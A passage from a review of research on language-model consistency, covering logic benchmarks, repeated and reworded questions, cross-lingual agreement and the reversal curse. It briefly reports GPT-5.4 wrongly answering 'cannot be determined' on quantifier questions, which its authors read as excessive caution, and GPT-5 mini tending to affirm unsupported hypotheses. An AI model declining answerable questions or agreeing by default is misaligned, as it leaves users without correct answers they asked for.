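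| Contrapositive | 98.6 | 95.9 | 92.8 | 93.8 | 72.4 |
| All five versions | 96.9 | 89.4 | 86.9 | 86.6 | 60.3 |

Changing a question to the passive voice made almost no difference to GPT-5.4-mini, while contrapositives and double negations caused most of its failures. This pattern was much weaker in the other models. Claude Sonnet 4 did about as well on contrapositives as on the passive voice, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better on contrapositives. All five models handled De Morgan's laws well, so combining "not" with "and" or "or" isn't difficult for them in itself.

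### Why more reasoning helped only one model

GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini have a setting that controls how much they reason before answering. Raising it from none to high increased the share of families that GPT-5.4-mini got fully right from 60.3% to 85.4%, but GPT-5.4 stayed at 86.6%. The results by category explain why GPT-5.4 did not improve:

| Category | GPT-5.4, no reasoning | GPT-5.4, high reasoning |
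|---|---|---|
| Nested negation | 50% | 94% |
| Conditional fallacies | 84% | 98% |
| Propositional logic | 86% | 100% |
| Syllogisms | 94% | 94% |
| De Morgan's laws | 100% | 100% |
| Multi-step inference | 100% | 100% |
| Quantifiers | 92% | 20% |

Each category has 50 families. With reasoning, the number of fully correct families rose by 36 across the top three rows and fell by 36 in the last row (own calculation). Outside the quantifier category, the share of fully correct families rose from 85.7% to 97.7%.

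GPT-5.4-mini's score for rewriting quantifiers also fell, from 90% to 70%, but the model still improved overall because it had more errors to fix. It failed on the contrapositive in about 80 of 290 families without reasoning and about 16 with it. GPT-5.4 failed in only about 18 without reasoning (own calculations from the percentages).

Prompting the models to reason step by step raised GPT-5.4-mini's score by 1.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and left GPT-5.4's unchanged.

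All 119 of GPT-5.4's quantifier errors with high reasoning were wrong "cannot be determined" answers. Gu and Chen interpret these as excessive caution. If they are right, the low score reflects a failure to draw valid conclusions, which is closer to missing a consequence than to denying one.

But how often GPT-5.4 declined to answer depended on the wording. It answered "cannot be determined" to 24 of the 50 base questions and to 38 of the 50 double negations. So in at least 14 families, it answered the base question correctly but declined to answer the equivalent double negation. That breaks the rule that equivalent questions get the same answer, even though the two replies don't contradict each other.

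### Are the other failures contradictions?

CRTBench requires correct answers, so a model with a coherent but false belief would fail. This can explain few of GPT-5.4-mini's failures. The model failed on about 139 families but got the base question wrong in only about four (own calculation). In the rest, it answered the base question correctly and an equivalent or opposite question incorrectly. Those two answers can't both be true unless the wrong one was "cannot be determined", which Gu and Chen count only for GPT-5.4.

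It is less clear that these contradictions would appear in ordinary use. GPT-5.4 without reasoning failed on half of the nested negation families, and these make up 25 of its 47 failures. This category includes questions with three negations in a row about whether cats are mammals. People rarely write such sentences and find them hard to follow. Gu and Chen suggest that negation causes much more trouble for language models than for people, but they did not test people on their questions. Jang and colleagues tested five people on 30 questions each and found an inconsistency of 0.7%, but only for symmetry. Without a similar baseline for stacked negations, CRTBench can't separate a weakness of language models from the difficulty of the sentences.

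The contrapositive questions require a longer inference than the base questions. In the base version of the rain example, the rule leads directly from rain to wet ground. The contrapositive version says that if the ground were not wet, it would not be raining. The model has to reason backward from this rule and the fact that it is raining to conclude that the ground must be wet. A model could agree that the two rules are equivalent and still make a mistake in the longer inference. Also, some of the questions labeled as contrapositives are not contrapositives. One asks whether it would be incorrect to claim that cats are not mammals, which contains no rule to reverse.

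*Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* argues that logically sound conclusions differ systematically from the inferences people usually make and accept. For example, someone who hears that some students passed will usually assume that others failed, although in logic "some" is compatible with "all". A model trained on human writing may follow the conversational meaning, and a test scored by formal logic would then count a normal reading as an error.

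Everyday questions avoid stacked negations, but it is harder to determine what their answers imply. In the undergraduate thesis *Flip It and Reverse It*, Smith (2026) tested four models on everyday decisions by reordering the options and by swapping the premise with the option the model had chosen. The models were fully consistent in 46% to 66% of cases. Smith calls the swap "contrapositive-style", but swapping the two halves of a conditional produces an equivalent claim only if both halves are also negated. "If it is raining, the ground is wet" does not entail "if the ground is wet, it is raining", since the water may have come from a hose. Some of the measured inconsistency may therefore be legitimate.

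Smith also found that every model was more consistent when the link between premise and choice seemed more likely. A model that applied a logical rule based only on form would do equally well with likely and unlikely content. Smith suggests that models represent unusual relationships less coherently because those relationships appear less often in training text.

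## Does the answer change when the question is reworded or repeated?

In most logical tests, a model has to reason from one claim to another. It should be easier for a model to keep its answer when only the presentation of the question changes. Researchers vary the presentation in four ways:

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Repetition | "Which country is Oslo in?" in two separate conversations |
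| Wording | "Which country is Oslo in?" and "Oslo is a city in what country?" |
| Layout | options labeled 1 to 4 instead of A to D, or "Norway" listed last instead of first |
| Task | "Which country is Oslo in?" and "Is it correct to say that Oslo is in Norway?" |

### Asking again

In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT whether each of 719 hypotheses from 127 articles in marketing and management journals was true or false. They sent the same prompt ten times for each hypothesis and counted an answer as correct if it matched the article's finding. They tested GPT-3.5 in mid-2024 and GPT-5 mini in mid-2025.

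| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 76.5% | 80% |
| Hypotheses it got right all ten times | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| Hypotheses it got wrong all ten times | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| Hypotheses with mixed answers (own calculation) | 19.8% | 13.2% |

Cicek and colleagues stress that GPT-5 mini gave at least one wrong answer on more than a quarter of the hypotheses. But on about half of those it was wrong every time, so its answers varied on only 13.2% of all hypotheses. Ten answers disagree most when they split five and five, and then 25 of the 45 pairs conflict. Someone who asked twice about a random hypothesis would therefore have received conflicting answers at most about 7% of the time (own calculation).

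The changes also mostly cancelled out. GPT-5 mini's accuracy stayed between 78% and 81% in all ten rounds, so anyone looking only at the overall score would have missed the changes.

Repeating a question and comparing the answers, as Cicek and colleagues advise managers to do, would catch only a minority of GPT-5 mini's errors. About 20% of its answers were wrong, and 13.9 of those 20 percentage points came from hypotheses it got wrong every time. Repetition can't expose these errors, which make up roughly 70% of its wrong answers (own calculation).

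Some of the consistency may come from a tendency to say "true". When the articles had not supported a hypothesis, GPT-5 mini was right only 16.4% of the time. Washington State University's *AI gets a D*, a press release about the study, describes the model as only about 60% better than chance, which assumes that guessing would be right half the time. But the model's overall accuracy was 80%, which is possible only if at least about 76% of the hypotheses were supported (own calculation). A program that always answered "true" would therefore have scored at least about 76%, with perfect consistency.

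### Asking again on another day

Widely used chatbots can also change their answers when asked the same question again. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a 2026 report by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, researchers asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. They checked the repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand. One of their criteria was whether a chatbot gave materially the same answer over time and across different wordings.

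The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and Full Fact found clear failures of consistency in only "a handful of cases". *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, an article by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, names the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, and describes some of their mistakes. Several correctly said on some days that England last won a major football trophy in 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship, but said 2022 on other days.

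Another error came from arithmetic. On 4 August, Gemini reported that 12,210 migrants had reached the UK in small boats in the first half of the year. It had subtracted the arrivals in July (2,316) from the total up to 1 August (14,526), so its answer wrongly included arrivals on 1 August. The model may have had no fixed belief about this number, since it calculated it from figures that changed daily.

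Consistency over time isn't always desirable, because the right answer can change. On 15 September, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July.

Live search can also change a chatbot's answers. For an analysis published in August 2026, Full Fact asked chatbots the same questions before and after publishing fact checks on the topics. Grok and one Gemini model used the fact checks to answer correctly that some AI-generated images of Earth were not real, but two other Gemini models still got this wrong. Grok also stopped attributing a false quotation to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then claimed that he was not the mayor.

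A chatbot that searches the web may answer the same question differently on Monday than on Sunday because it found a different article, which need not mean that its beliefs conflict. The company may also have updated the model or its standing instructions. Tests that repeat a question daily measure how reliable a chatbot is for its users, but they usually can't separate these causes from random sampling.

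### Changing the wording or the layout

Elazar and colleagues introduced ParaRel, an early test of rewording, in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021). ParaRel expresses the same fact in several fill-in-the-blank sentences, such as "Oslo is located in ___" and "Oslo can be found in ___", and checks whether a model fills them with the same word. They found that models like BERT were often inconsistent. According to Novikova and colleagues, early studies such as this one compared the wording of answers, while later ones compared their meaning.

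Sclar and colleagues then tested changes that leave every word of the question alone. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), they introduced FormatSpread, which varies details such as spacing, capitalization and the punctuation between parts of a prompt. It measures the gap between the best and the worst result:

spread = highest accuracy over all formats − lowest accuracy over all formats.

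A model with a large spread could look strong or weak depending on which format a tester happened to choose.

The order of the options in a multiple-choice question can also change the answer, if a model tends to pick a particular position. Suppose a model answers 60% of a set of four-option questions correctly, whatever the order, and picks the first option on the rest. It will score 100% if the right answer is always first, 60% if it is always last, and about 70% if the order is random. To detect this, a tester has to ask the same question several times with the right answer in different positions.

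Such effects can change which model looks best. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) report that relabeling the options from letters to numbers completely reversed the ranking of four open models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. But they argue that the problem came mainly from how testers scored the answers.

### Is the model inconsistent, or the scoring?

Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks. They wrote 12 versions of the instructions for each, varying the phrasing, the option labels and the requested form of the reply. The usual scoring method for multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the options, rather than using its written reply. This can mislead when the instructions ask for a sentence like "I have chosen option B", because a model that is about to write "I" may assign very little probability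 to any of the four letters. On free-text questions, rigid matching can penalize a correct answer for its phrasing. For instance, "fifty years" gets only half marks when the reference answer is "50 years".

They then let each model write its reply and had another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judge whether it matched the correct answer. This made the differences between prompts much smaller. Under the usual scoring, the accuracy of Gemma-2 (a 9-billion-parameter model) on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points, which fell to 0.5 points with the judge. The average correlation between different prompts' rankings of the four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means an identical order.

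Two further checks support their argument. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the standard scoring program already recognizes equivalent expressions, and the rankings were stable with or without the judge. The problem also appears in an older model, Llama 2 7B, for which the judge reduced the standard deviation from 14.1 points to 1.8. Some of the sensitivity that earlier studies reported may therefore have come from their scoring.

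This is good evidence that a model's total score depends less on the prompt than it seemed to. It doesn't show that the model gives the same answer each time, because gains on some questions can offset losses on others. Hua and colleagues also had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, using one model per benchmark. The table gives the share of questions on which all 12 answers were right or all 12 were wrong:

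| Benchmark | Model | Same result for all 12 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | Gemma-2 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA (school science) | Gemma-2 | 80% |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Gemma-2 | 52% |
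| All six | both | 73% |

For someone who wants to know what a model believes, these figures suggest that the choice of prompt matters substantially, although Hua and colleagues read them as confirming that prompts have minimal impact on correctness. On 27% of the questions, at least one of the 12 prompts turned a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. Rigid scoring can't explain this, because people marked the answers, and random sampling can't either, because the models always chose the most likely token.

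The 27% is a rough estimate of how often answers changed. It is too low if a model gave different wrong answers to the same question, since these count as the same result. It may be too high for NarrativeQA, where the human markers often disagreed, and for MATH, where the worked examples in the prompt changed along with the wording. A question also counts as inconsistent if just one of its 12 results differs from the others.

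The study did not test whether rewording the questions, as ParaRel does, or reordering the options would change the answers. The two models in the table are also small and date from 2025 or earlier. Switching to the passive voice made little difference to the five models in Gu and Chen's logic test, but that is only one simple rewording.

### Producing an answer and judging it

A model can also contradict itself by rejecting its own answer. In *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (2023), Li and colleagues had a model answer a question (as the "generator") and then asked it whether that answer was correct (as the "validator"). A model fails this test if, for example, it answers "Norway" when asked which country Oslo is in and then marks that answer as incorrect.

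A model that tends to agree would pass this test by approving any answer. GPT-5 mini, for example, agreed with most of the unsupported hypotheses. A fair version of the test therefore also includes answers that the model didn't give.

A model can be rational to reject its own answer. Suppose it has a credence of 0.40 that Oslo is in Norway, 0.35 that it is in Sweden and 0.25 that it is in Denmark. If it has to name one country, "Norway" is its best guess. If someone then asks whether Oslo is in Norway, "no" is the better answer, because the model considers it 60% likely that Oslo is somewhere else. The two answers can't both be true, but they follow from the same coherent credences. The inconsistency is harder to justify when the model was confident in its first answer, or when it could have said that it was unsure.

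### Why wording affects the answer

One cause is that several words can express the same answer and divide its probability between them. This is known as surface form competition. Suppose a model responds to "Which country is Amsterdam in?" with these probabilities for the next word:

| Next word | Original question | Question asking for the official name |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 0.30 | 0.55 |
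| Holland | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Belgium | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Other | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The model assigns a probability of 0.58 to the right country, the Netherlands, in both cases. But if the program always picks the most likely word, it will choose "Belgium" for the original question and "Netherlands" for the reworded one. A judge that recognizes synonyms can't fix this, because the model wrote "Belgium". Sampling many answers and grouping them by meaning would show that the model favored the Netherlands both times.

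Rewording a question is more likely to change a model's answer when the model is uncertain. If new wording lowers its credence in a claim from 0.52 to 0.48, its most likely answer switches from "yes" to "no", although its belief has hardly changed. The same drop from 0.95 would leave the answer at "yes". This could explain why Gemma-2's results varied much more on graduate-level questions than on school science.

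Cues in the training text are a third possible cause. A model learns which words tend to occur together, so a familiar phrasing may bring out a fact that an unusual one does not. Wording can also suggest an answer regardless of the facts. For example, the models that Jang and colleagues trained treated "not" as a sign of contradiction. Published hypotheses might have a similar effect on ChatGPT, because they read like findings whether or not the data supported them. Hua and colleagues point out that instruction tuning exposes models to many phrasings of the same tasks, which should make them less dependent on any one phrasing. But such training can't cover every way of asking about every fact, and it doesn't teach a model to treat two phrasings alike if they lead to different answers in its training text.

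## Does a model give the same facts in every language?

Translation changes nearly every word of a question but keeps its meaning, so a consistent model should give the same facts in every language. Comparing its accuracy in two languages doesn't test this. In the invented example below, a model names five capitals in English and in Hungarian (its Hungarian answers appear in translation):

| Capital of | Answer in English | Answer in Hungarian | Correct answer |
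|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Oslo | Bergen | Oslo |
| Canada | Ottawa | Toronto | Ottawa |
| Turkey | Istanbul | Ankara | Ankara |
| Brazil | Rio de Janeiro | Brasília | Brasília |
| Australia | Sydney | Sydney | Canberra |

The model's accuracy is 40% in both languages, but its answers agree only on Australia, where both are wrong. Higher accuracy reduces the possible disagreement but doesn't eliminate it. With 60% accuracy in each language, the model could answer anywhere from 20% to 60% of the questions correctly in both.

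### Measuring agreement with RankC

One simple measure takes the facts a model gets right in at least one of two languages and counts how many it gets right in both. This leaves out mistakes the model makes in both languages, such as naming Sydney as Australia's capital. *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (Qi, Fernández and Bisazza, 2023) introduces RankC, a score designed to be independent of accuracy. It compares how a model ranks a fixed list of candidate answers in each language.

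Suppose a question has N candidates, ranked by the probability the model gives them. P@j is the share of the top j candidates that the two rankings have in common. The score for one question is

consistency = Σⱼ wⱼ × P@j, where wⱼ = e^(N−j) / Σₖ e^(N−k),

and RankC is the average over all questions. The weights add up to 1 and shrink quickly, so the model's first choice counts most.

In an example from the paper, a model ranks three candidates for the original language of *The Godfather*. Its order is Italian, English, Russian when asked in English, and Italian, Russian, English when asked in Spanish. The top candidates match, the top two share one of two, and the top three share all three:

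0.67 × 1 + 0.24 × 1/2 + 0.09 × 1 = 0.88.

The score is high even though both first choices are wrong. If the Spanish order had been English, Italian, Russian, the first choices would have differed and the score would have been 0.33.

Because two rankings of the same list always overlap somewhat, RankC can't be zero. Random rankings would score about 16% with ten candidates and about 38% with four (own calculations), so scores from tests with different numbers of candidates aren't comparable.

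Qi and colleagues tested models that are now old on 6,792 fill-in-the-blank questions in 17 languages, with about ten candidate answers each. The average RankC between languages was 25% for BLOOM-3b and about 32% for mT5-large and XLM-RoBERTa-large. A score of 25% means that BLOOM's first choices matched between languages at most about 40% of the time (own calculation). Increasing BLOOM's size from 560 million to 3 billion parameters raised its average accuracy from 21% to 26%, but raised its RankC by only 2 points.

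### Where does the fact get lost?

A model may give a fact in English but not in Greek for either of two reasons. When asked in Greek, it may fail to retrieve what it learned from English text, because it stored the fact separately for each language or doesn't connect the Greek name with the English one. Or it may retrieve the fact in an internal form that both languages share, then fail to produce the Greek word for it.

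Qi and colleagues found signs of separate storage by changing a fact inside BLOOM-3b. They used an English sentence to edit the model's weights so that it would output that Steve Jobs worked for Microsoft, then compared its scores for "Apple" and "Microsoft". Apple's share of the two scores fell from 0.95 to 0.19 in English. It also fell to 0.12 in Spanish and 0.24 in Vietnamese, which both had a high RankC with English. It was still 0.81 in Hungarian and 0.91 in Greek, which both had a low RankC with English. Five other edits followed the same pattern, although Apple's equivalent in those edits sometimes lost more of its share in Hungarian and Greek.

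The number of word pieces two languages shared was the best predictor of RankC. Across 53 languages, its correlation with RankC was about 0.7, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 for how closely the languages were related. Qi and colleagues therefore suspected that facts spread between languages mainly through shared spellings. But a later comparison in *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?* (Ai, Ihsani and Kan, 2025) doesn't fit this explanation well. A model with a vocabulary more than three times as large as a similar model's was slightly more consistent, even though a larger vocabulary reduces the overlap between languages.

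**Entity alignment** is a model's ability to recognize that names in different languages refer to the same thing. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, measured it by asking 12 models to translate the names in 2,619 facts between 17 languages. For the fact that Paris is the capital of France, a model had to translate both "Paris" and "France". They also asked the models for the facts and counted a fact as consistent if the model got it right in both languages being compared.

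Models were more consistent between languages when they could translate the names well, with a correlation above 0.7 for the subject of the fact (France, in the example). When a model failed every translation of a fact's names, it got the fact right in both languages less than 10% of the time. These results don't establish that poor alignment causes inconsistency, since a model may be bad at both translating an obscure name and recalling anything about it.

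Liu and colleagues therefore tried supplying the missing link. They added the English name to each question, so that a Japanese question about France contained "フランス (France)". The table shows, among facts that a model got right in at least one of two languages, the share that it got right in both:

| Model | Original question | With the English name added |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.78 | 0.83 |
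| Qwen3 8B | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| OLMo 2 13B (trained mainly on English) | 0.39 | 0.55 |

The gains suggest that failure to recognize names causes some of the inconsistency, especially in a model trained mainly on English. This explanation is less convincing for the stronger multilingual models. Gemma 3 12B could translate at least one name in almost every fact, in at least one direction, but it got only 64% of facts right in both languages. Facts whose names it couldn't translate at all made up only about 1% of its failures (own calculation), though its failures also include facts it didn't know in any language.

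### Looking inside the layers

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and researchers can estimate which word the model would predict at each layer. Ai and colleagues used these estimates to find where in the model agreement between languages fails. They took English sentences such as "Paris is the capital of" and replaced only the subject's name with its equivalent in Arabic, Tamil or another language. The rest stayed in English, so the model did not have to translate its answer.

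Agreement with the all-English sentence did not rise steadily from layer to layer. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, it declined through the layers when the name was in Arabic or Tamil. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it recovered from the middle layers onward but dropped at the last layer. Other types of model had bottlenecks elsewhere, so these results don't show that all models share one faulty layer.

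Ai and colleagues then copied the activity of selected neurons from the English run into the mixed-language run. This raised agreement in the small Llama model but not the large one. In the two other types of model they tested, it raised agreement only in the large versions. Copying this activity can therefore affect consistency, but the results are too uneven to show that the same mechanism operates in every model.

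Evidence also suggests that models sometimes recall a fact but fail to express it in the language of the question. In *PolyFact*, von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) traced a Spanish question through the layers of OLMo 2 7B. In the later layers, "London" ranked high while the correct Spanish form, "Londres", ranked low. A Chinese question showed the same pattern. After they trained the model to answer consistently, the Spanish and Chinese forms overtook the English ones. These two examples don't show how often this happens, but Ai and colleagues cite earlier research that also placed the inconsistency in a late translation stage, after the model had recalled the fact in a form close to English.

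Both kinds of failure therefore seem to occur, and they have different implications for what the model believes. For example, a model that answers "London" instead of "Londres" to a Spanish question has given the right fact in the wrong language.

Well-known facts are a poor test of whether knowledge passes between languages. A model may know the capital of France in English and Greek because it read the fact in both. Google's *ECLeKTic* (2025) avoids this problem by asking about facts documented in only one language, so a model that answers correctly in another language must have transferred the knowledge. The model must answer from memory, without a document in the prompt.

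### PolyFact and the attempt to train for agreement

PolyFact is a set of 58,807 multiple-choice questions in 12 languages, based on the database Wikidata. In an early version, a program that always picked the option most often correct elsewhere in the dataset scored 70% without using any factual knowledge. This shortcut worked equally well in every language, so it would have made models look more consistent than they were. After Von Rad and colleagues replaced the wrong options, the program scored 29%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

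They tested OLMo 2 7B, trained mostly on English, and Qwen2.5 7B, which is more multilingual. Before further training, Qwen got 54% of questions right in the nine languages with the most training text, but it got only 5.3% of facts right in all 12 languages. If its errors in different languages were unrelated, that second figure would be 0.03% (own calculation), so its answers in different languages were far from independent.

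Von Rad and colleagues then compared four ways of training the models on PolyFact:

- **Supervised fine-tuning** teaches the correct answer in each language separately.
- **Direct consistency optimization (DCO)**, from *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (2026), trains a model to rank the options in the same order in every language. It needs no answer key.
- **CM-Align** uses the model's behavior in English as the standard for other languages.
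- **Reinforcement learning** rewards answers that the model generates itself. For each fact, the model answers eight times in all 12 languages. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong option 0, and a reply that matches no option −0.5, with a bonus point if all 12 languages are correct. The method compares rewards across all the languages together, so it concentrates on facts where the answers differ.

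The table gives each model's starting scores as percentages, followed by the change in percentage points after training. Multiple-choice accuracy covers the nine languages with the most training text. The free-form questions come from another dataset and have no answer options.

| | Multiple-choice accuracy | RankC | Free-form accuracy, trained languages | Free-form accuracy, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
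| **OLMo 2 7B at the start** | 46.7 | 57.3 | 24.6 | 13.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | +4.1 | −0.6 | +1.3 | −0.3 |
| DCO | +0.9 | +5.9 | +6.3 | +4.0 |
| CM-Align | +3.1 | +1.6 | +11.8 | +8.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | +2.7 | −0.1 | +8.4 | +5.9 |
| **Qwen2.5 7B at the start** | 54.2 | 62.4 | 47.7 | 35.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | +6.9 | +3.3 | +2.8 | +4.1 |
| DCO | +5.2 | +5.9 | −0.6 | +0.1 |
| CM-Align | +2.9 | +1.1 | +5.6 | +3.2 |
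| Reinforcement learning | +5.2 | +1.6 | +9.4 | +8.2 |

No method was best on every measure. Supervised fine-tuning improved multiple-choice accuracy most, and DCO improved agreement most. On free-form questions, CM-Align worked best for OLMo and reinforcement learning worked best for Qwen. Von Rad and colleagues suggest that DCO may help less on free-form questions because it mainly shifts probability among answers that are already available, while free-form questions require the model to come up with the answer itself.

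DCO also made some errors more consistent. The share of facts that OLMo got right in all 12 languages rose by 4.7 points, but the share it got wrong in the same way in all 12 also rose, by 2.6 points. Much of the free-form improvement from reinforcement learning came from fewer incoherent replies, such as random numbers, so not all of it reflects better access to facts.

Training the models on more translated text did not solve the problem. Von Rad and colleagues trained both models on TED talks in the same 12 languages, and free-form accuracy in those languages fell by 7.5 points for OLMo and 8.8 for Qwen.

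Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models*, also found that gains depend on question format. DCO raised RankC for all three models on each of three datasets. But training on fill-in-the-blank facts had little effect on RankC in a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while training on a different multiple-choice test raised it by 4 to 7 points.

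They also tested a method that adjusts a model's internal activity while it answers. In one case, it raised RankC by 26.5 points and lowered accuracy by 27.2 points. The model had begun to choose the same letter almost every time, so its answers were consistent across languages but no more accurate than guessing.

### When should the answers differ?

Sometimes a model's answers differ between languages only because the names do. "London" and "Londres" are the same city, and Ai and colleagues note that the Chinese name for China is "Zhongguo". A test therefore has to accept every local name. Even a list of official names can be misleading, because Wikidata often lists people and companies under their English names in other languages. Von Rad and colleagues suspect that training on such labels taught their model to answer in English when a local name existed.

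Different answers can also be correct because customs differ. Qi, Wang and colleagues give the example of asking whether to leave a tip at a restaurant. The usual answer is yes in English and no in Japanese, because each language suggests a different setting. But the language of a question doesn't reliably show where the person is. An English speaker visiting Tokyo needs the answer for Japan, and a Spanish speaker could be in Madrid or Mexico City. A model could avoid the conflict by saying which country its answer applies to, since "people in Japan don't usually tip" is equally true in English.

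Training a model to agree across languages could erase differences that ought to remain. To check, Qi, Wang and colleagues took questions from GeoMLAMA, a set about regional facts and customs, whose correct answers differed between English and Chinese. They tested Qwen2.5 7B on these questions before and after DCO training on ordinary facts. Accuracy changed by no more than half a percentage point in either language. The result was similar for English and Persian, but the model started with only 16% accuracy in Persian, so it had little local knowledge to lose.

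The risk was more visible when models had to write their own answers to questions about everyday life in different countries. In most cases, accuracy outside English changed by less than a point after DCO training. The largest drop was 4.3 points, from 48.6%, for Gemma 3 4B after training on commonsense questions.

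## Why can a model know that A is B but not that B is A?

A model may give a fact when asked in English but not when asked in Greek, and a similar gap can appear within one language. In 2023, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but failed to name Tom Cruise when asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) named this pattern, in which a model that learns "A is B" from its training text does not automatically learn "B is A".

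### Experiments on invented people

Training text may state a real fact in either order, and outsiders can't check which order a model saw. Berglund and colleagues therefore used GPT-4 to invent people, each with a unique description, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 facts that put the name first and 30 that put the description first, each in 30 wordings. A third group of facts appeared in both orders, to show the model that such sentences can be turned around. They then asked about the first two groups in new wordings. The table gives the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model:

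| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

An accuracy of zero doesn't rule out partial learning, because the right name could have become more likely without becoming the most likely. Berglund and colleagues checked for this by comparing the probabilities of the right name and a random name from the training data. They found no statistically significant difference in any of 12 training runs across four sizes of GPT-3. A larger dataset and a different family of models didn't help either.

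Instructions showed the same effect. Llama models trained on sentences of the form "Answer [question] with [answer]" answered more than 80% of the questions correctly. When the training sentences put the answer before the question, the models answered less than 7% correctly.

### Celebrities and their parents

Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It named the right parent 79% of the time, which produced 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they asked it to name a child of each of these parents, it named the celebrity at least once in ten tries for only 33% of the pairs. The gap is larger than the difference between 79% and 33%, because the pairs include only GPT-4's correct answers, so its score on them in the first direction was 100% by construction.

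The celebrity test is weaker evidence than the test with invented people. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to avoid identifying private individuals, although Llama models without that training were also much better at naming parents than children. The questions also differ in difficulty, since many people may share a parent's name. A model that has read a fact in both orders will pass the test even if it can't reverse facts. The Tom Cruise question is probably useless now, because articles about the paper give the answer.

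Newer models still fail when researchers control the training text. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B, a model released in 2025, on text about the same kind of invented celebrities. With ordinary next-word training, the model's accuracy in the reverse direction was close to zero.

### Why next-word training works in one direction

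Next-word training on "A is B" raises the probability of B after A, but it doesn't necessarily change the probability of A after B. Suppose, for example, that a language has four words, and the model is a table with a row for each word that scores every possible next word. To turn a row of scores into probabilities, the model raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. All scores start at 0, so every possible next word has a probability of 25%.

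Now train the table on "Norway Oslo", short for "the capital of Norway is Oslo". With a step size of 1, each training step raises the score of the right word by 1 minus its probability, and lowers the score of every other word in that row by its own probability. After one step, two of the table's rows look like this:

| Current word | Norway | Oslo | Peru | Lima |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | −0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
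| Oslo | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The probability of "Oslo" after "Norway" has risen from 25% to 48%, and more training steps will bring it close to 100%. The probability of "Norway" after "Oslo" stays at 25% however long training lasts, because no example begins with "Oslo".

Real models don't keep a separate row for every word, so learning about one word can affect others. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, asked whether this is enough to carry a fact across. They first replaced the table with a matrix Θ, in which the score of word y after word x is

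score = xᵀ Θ y,

where x and y are the lists of numbers that represent the two words. If every word has a coordinate to itself, this is exactly the table above. They proved that the reverse direction also stays almost unlearned when the lists are long and random, because such lists barely overlap. The training data even contained other pairs in both orders, but these did nothing for the pair that appeared in only one.

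They then analyzed a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It had one layer and was trained on three-token sentences. As training continues, the probability of the trained answer approaches 1. The probability of the reverse answer never exceeds 1/M, where M is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, so the model does no better than a uniform guess. The proof assumes that each name is one token and that the weights start at zero. But a 24-layer model behaved the same way when they trained it on 140 pairs in both orders and 60 pairs in one order. It learned the training sentences almost perfectly but did no better than chance on the 60 missing reversals.

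The same analysis applies to chains of facts. If the one-layer model learns "A leads to B" and "B leads to C" from separate sentences, its probability of producing C directly from A also stays at or below chance. It can reach C by writing out B first. This may explain some cases in which models accept two premises but fail to infer what follows from them.

A text predictor could avoid this failure. People often vary the order of a sentence, so a document that contains "A is B" makes it more likely that another contains "B is A". After reading "A is B", an ideal learner would raise the probability of both. Berglund and colleagues suggest that ordinary training doesn't do this because each update depends only on how well the model predicted B from A, not on whether it will later have to predict A from B.

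### Word order or meaning?

A model might also fail to reverse a fact because it doesn't understand the relation. To get from "A is the father of B" to "B is the son of A", it has to know that "son" is the inverse of "father" (when B is male). Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, designed an experiment to separate the two explanations. They trained small models from scratch on text about invented families, which a program had generated from a knowledge graph, a database of facts that link pairs of things. For the families in the test, the text gave each relationship in one order only, such as "A is the father of B". They could then ask four kinds of question:

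| Question | Answer | Order of the names | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is the father of whom? | B | as in training | same |
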